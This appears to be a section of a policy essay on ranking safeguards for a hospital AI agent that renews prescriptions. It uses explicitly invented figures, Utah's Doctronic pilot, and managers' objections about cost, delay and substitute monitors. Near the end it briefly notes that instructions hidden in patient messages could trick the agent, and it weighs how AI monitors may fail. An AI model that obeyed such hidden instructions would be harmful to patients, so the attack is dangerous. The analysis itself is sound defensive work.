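Many organisations buy AI to work faster, so they will often object that a control slows the AI down. The weight this objection deserves depends on who bears the delay.

A company that answers fewer customers or launches after a competitor loses revenue, which is a cost. If patients wait longer for medicine, their health may suffer, and the definition of feasible allows a deployer to consider that. But if the deployer could remove the wait by hiring more people, its objection is to paying them. A shortage of qualified people is a real obstacle while it lasts, but it would usually justify a later deadline, with the system restricted until then, rather than a permanent refusal.

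### A hospital's prescription agent

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to read patients' messages and renew their prescriptions. This is realistic, because Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on to Utah's pilots, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

All the figures for this hospital are invented. It renews 40,000 prescriptions a year, of which 10,000 are for medicines that require regular blood tests. A *harmful renewal* is one that a doctor with the patient's full record would have refused because it could cause injury, though most such renewals injure nobody.

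| Harmful renewals a year | Agent alone | Doctors alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 renewals that need no blood tests | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 renewals that need blood tests | 700 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 300 |

The agent's overall rate of 2 per cent is plausible. According to Nonalgorithmic, Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests between January and September 2026, and its AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 renewals, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI over safety. If those 13 were among the completed renewals, they made up a little over 2 per cent of them. Disagreement doesn't prove harm, though, and a hospital's patients may be sicker than Doctronic's.

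Doctors make mistakes too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes that clinicians covering for a colleague often approve queued refills with little individual review.

#### Harmful renewals at each rank

Assume that the passive, active and procedural safeguards catch 50, 60 and 70 per cent of the agent's harmful renewals respectively, and that doctors correctly handle the cases those safeguards stop. Each control on its own would have this effect:

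| Control | At the hospital | Harmful renewals a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent renews whatever it judges safe | 800 |
| First order | No agent, so doctors handle every request | 300 |
| Second order | The agent's connection covers only medicines that need no blood tests, and doctors handle the rest | 100 + 200 = 300 |
| Passive | Prescribing software rejects every agent renewal for a patient with no check-up in the past year | 400 |
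| Active | A second AI compares each renewal with the patient's record and blocks doubtful ones | 320 |
| Procedural | A doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | 240 |

The lowest-ranked control gives the best result, and removing the agent is no better than narrowing it. If the team copied the refinery wording exactly, it would still have to recommend doing without the agent, which is clearly feasible because the hospital has no agent now. The same reasoning would rule out almost any new AI system.

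The comparison with human error in the third clause avoids this. The narrower agent handles three-quarters of the renewals and leaves patients as safe as doctors alone do, so the team can recommend it. The team could not use the exception for the unrestricted agent without safeguards, because that agent would cause 500 more harmful renewals a year than the doctors.

The exception weakens the ranking, and a team under pressure could produce optimistic figures. It therefore applies only to measures that return work to people, and the deployer must later test whether the chosen measures work.

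The table's 70 per cent catch rate for the doctor's approval depends on doctors reading 40,000 renewals a year with care, while the narrower agent's result does not depend on anyone's attention. If fatigue or trust in the agent cut the catch rate to 40 per cent, 480 harmful renewals would get through.

Combining the safeguards seems to remove the need to narrow the agent. If they failed independently, an unrestricted agent with all three would cause:

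800 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 48 harmful renewals a year.

But all three safeguards rely on the same patient record. If 200 of the agent's harmful renewals involve a blood test result held by another clinic, all three will miss them, and the total will be just over 200. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* article makes the same point about Doctronic: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

The narrower agent with the same three safeguards would also leave about 200 harmful renewals, nearly all of them by doctors. The two arrangements differ most when the safeguards fail. If all three failed, the hospital would have 300 harmful renewals a year with the narrower agent and 800 with the unrestricted one. That difference is the best reason to narrow the agent first and then add safeguards.

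In May, Utah's office proposed measures of several ranks for Doctronic. Removing flecainide from the list narrows what the AI can do. Requiring current laboratory results before the AI renews certain blood thinners is closest to a passive safeguard. Screening questions that send patients with signs of bleeding to a doctor are an active safeguard, and regular visits to a doctor are a procedural one.

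#### The cost of waiting for the analysis

Critics could fairly object that the duty would delay systems that help people. Suppose the analysis takes three months. If the hospital would have launched the narrower agent with all its safeguards anyway, the delay results in about 25 more harmful renewals, a quarter of the yearly difference between 300 and 200. If it would have launched the unrestricted agent with no safeguards, the delay prevents 125 harmful renewals.

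On these figures, the delay is worthwhile if there is more than a one in six chance that the hospital would otherwise have launched the unrestricted agent. A three-month delay would be much harder to justify for a system that could do little harm, so the duty should not cover such systems.

### Three refusals by the hospital's managers

The team recommends the narrower agent and all three safeguards. The software rule and the second AI will not be ready at launch, so the team also recommends that a doctor approve every renewal by the agent until the hospital has installed and tested both. The managers raise three objections to these recommendations.

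#### "It costs too much"

The managers first refuse to narrow the agent's role because doctors would then have to handle 10,000 renewals a year. At three minutes each, these would take 500 hours and cost $75,000 at $150 an hour.

This refusal fails because cost is the only reason for it. The managers are objecting to a smaller saving, since doctors currently spend $300,000 worth of time on all 40,000 renewals and the narrower agent would still save $225,000.

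They might rewrite the refusal to cite a shortage of doctors, which is a permitted kind of reason. Paper compliance often replaces a real motive with an acceptable one. The hospital would still have to explain why doctors who handle 40,000 renewals now could not handle 10,000. The doctor on the team could point this out in writing, and the regulator would receive both documents. But if nobody at the regulator read them, the hospital could launch the unrestricted agent on a bad excuse.

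#### "Patients will go without their medicine"

The managers next refuse the temporary requirement for a doctor's approval. They say approval would take two days and some patients would run out of medicine. Patients already wait that long, but the agent could end the wait, so the requirement would deprive them of a real benefit.

This is a health reason, and the managers support it with figures. At a yearly rate, a two-day wait would cause 1,500 patients to run out of medication, and 1 in 100 of them, or 15 people, would be injured. Doctors would catch 70 of the narrower agent's 100 harmful renewals. If 1 in 10 of those 70 would have caused an injury, requiring approval would prevent seven injuries, so it would do more harm than good.

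The managers can justify their refusal only if the hospital cannot shorten the wait. Suppose doctors approved renewals first for patients with less than three days' supply, and only 150 patients a year still ran out. The delay would then cause one or two injuries while the approvals would still prevent seven, so the managers would have to accept the recommendation with that change. If the faster queue required another doctor, their remaining objection would be to the cost.

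Utah's office made a similar argument when it considered requiring Doctronic to obtain patients' full medical records. It recommended only that the company encourage patients to share their records and note the reason if they decline. In its memorandum, the office cited an estimate that 22.1 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and another that failure to take medicine as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year.

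Those figures show that access to medicine matters, but not how many people the requirement would have left without it. The stricter option offered patients a free telehealth appointment instead, so it would mainly have excluded people who declined both. The office also argued that the list already left out drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring, but the same memorandum proposed blood tests for people taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list. Under the model clauses, a hospital would need better evidence than this to refuse.

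#### "We have something just as good"

Finally, the managers offer to let the agent renew every medicine and rely on the second AI to catch mistakes. On the assumed figures, that would leave 320 harmful renewals, compared with 300 with the narrower agent.

The substitute fails both tests, because it protects patients slightly less well and an active safeguard cannot replace a second order measure. The second test is harder to defend if the monitor is very good. A monitor that caught 90 per cent of harmful renewals would leave only 80, far fewer than the narrower agent would, but managers still could not make the swap under the clauses.

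The rule would be wrong in that case if the 90 per cent figure were reliable. But the managers would be relying on that figure before the monitor had been used with real patients, and they would have an interest in believing it. The hospital can instead install the monitor alongside the narrower agent and measure what it catches. If the monitor works well, the team could recommend wider permissions at the next analysis. This delays a real improvement by up to a year, or less if the hospital asks for an earlier analysis.

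The managers could also propose an agent that drafts renewals for every medicine but has no connection to the pharmacy, so that a doctor must send each one. Withholding the connection is a second order measure, so the proposal passes the test of rank. But its protection depends on doctors reading the drafts. They would have to catch at least 62.5 per cent of the harmful ones to match the narrower agent:

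800 × (1 − 0.625) = 300.

The hospital could find out by inserting known errors among the drafts. Without the requirement that a substitute protect people equally well, the hospital could count a doctor's hurried click as an inherent safety measure.

### When nobody can measure the risk

The hospital's managers might reject all these calculations by calling the team's estimates a material factual error, since nobody knows the agent's true error rate before it starts work. This objection should fail, because an uncertain estimate is not an error until someone shows that a fact behind it is wrong.

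A small trial would help less than the managers might expect. Under Doctronic's agreement, doctors were to review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reached a pharmacy. If the hospital reviewed 250 renewals and found none harmful, the true rate of harmful renewals could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, by the standard approximation for 95 per cent confidence (three divided by the number of cases). Over 30,000 renewals a year, that would be 360 harmful ones, more than three times the number assumed for the narrower agent. After 1,250 reviews with no harmful renewal, the upper bound would fall to 72 a year. The hospital could reasonably relax its interim limits as this evidence built up.

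Uncertainty can also make a team too demanding. Because a deployer cannot refuse a measure by arguing that the system is already safe enough, a team could require expensive protection against dangers it had only imagined. The requirement to describe how each hazard could harm someone limits this, but it does not specify how likely the harm must be. Two competent teams could reach different answers, and a regulator would have little basis for choosing between them.

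Deliberate attacks are especially hard to estimate because reviewing ordinary renewals would not show how often somebody will try to trick the hospital's agent with instructions hidden in a message. Outside testers found potential vulnerabilities in Doctronic's system under adversarial use, although the state concluded that the system's guardrails made harm to typical users much less likely.

The team can still limit the damage from an attack. The narrower agent would make about 82 renewals on an average day, so the pharmacy's software could refuse any beyond 150 a day. An attack that went unnoticed for two days could then affect at most 300 renewals. The cap would rarely delay a patient, and the hospital could adopt it without first agreeing on how likely an attack is.
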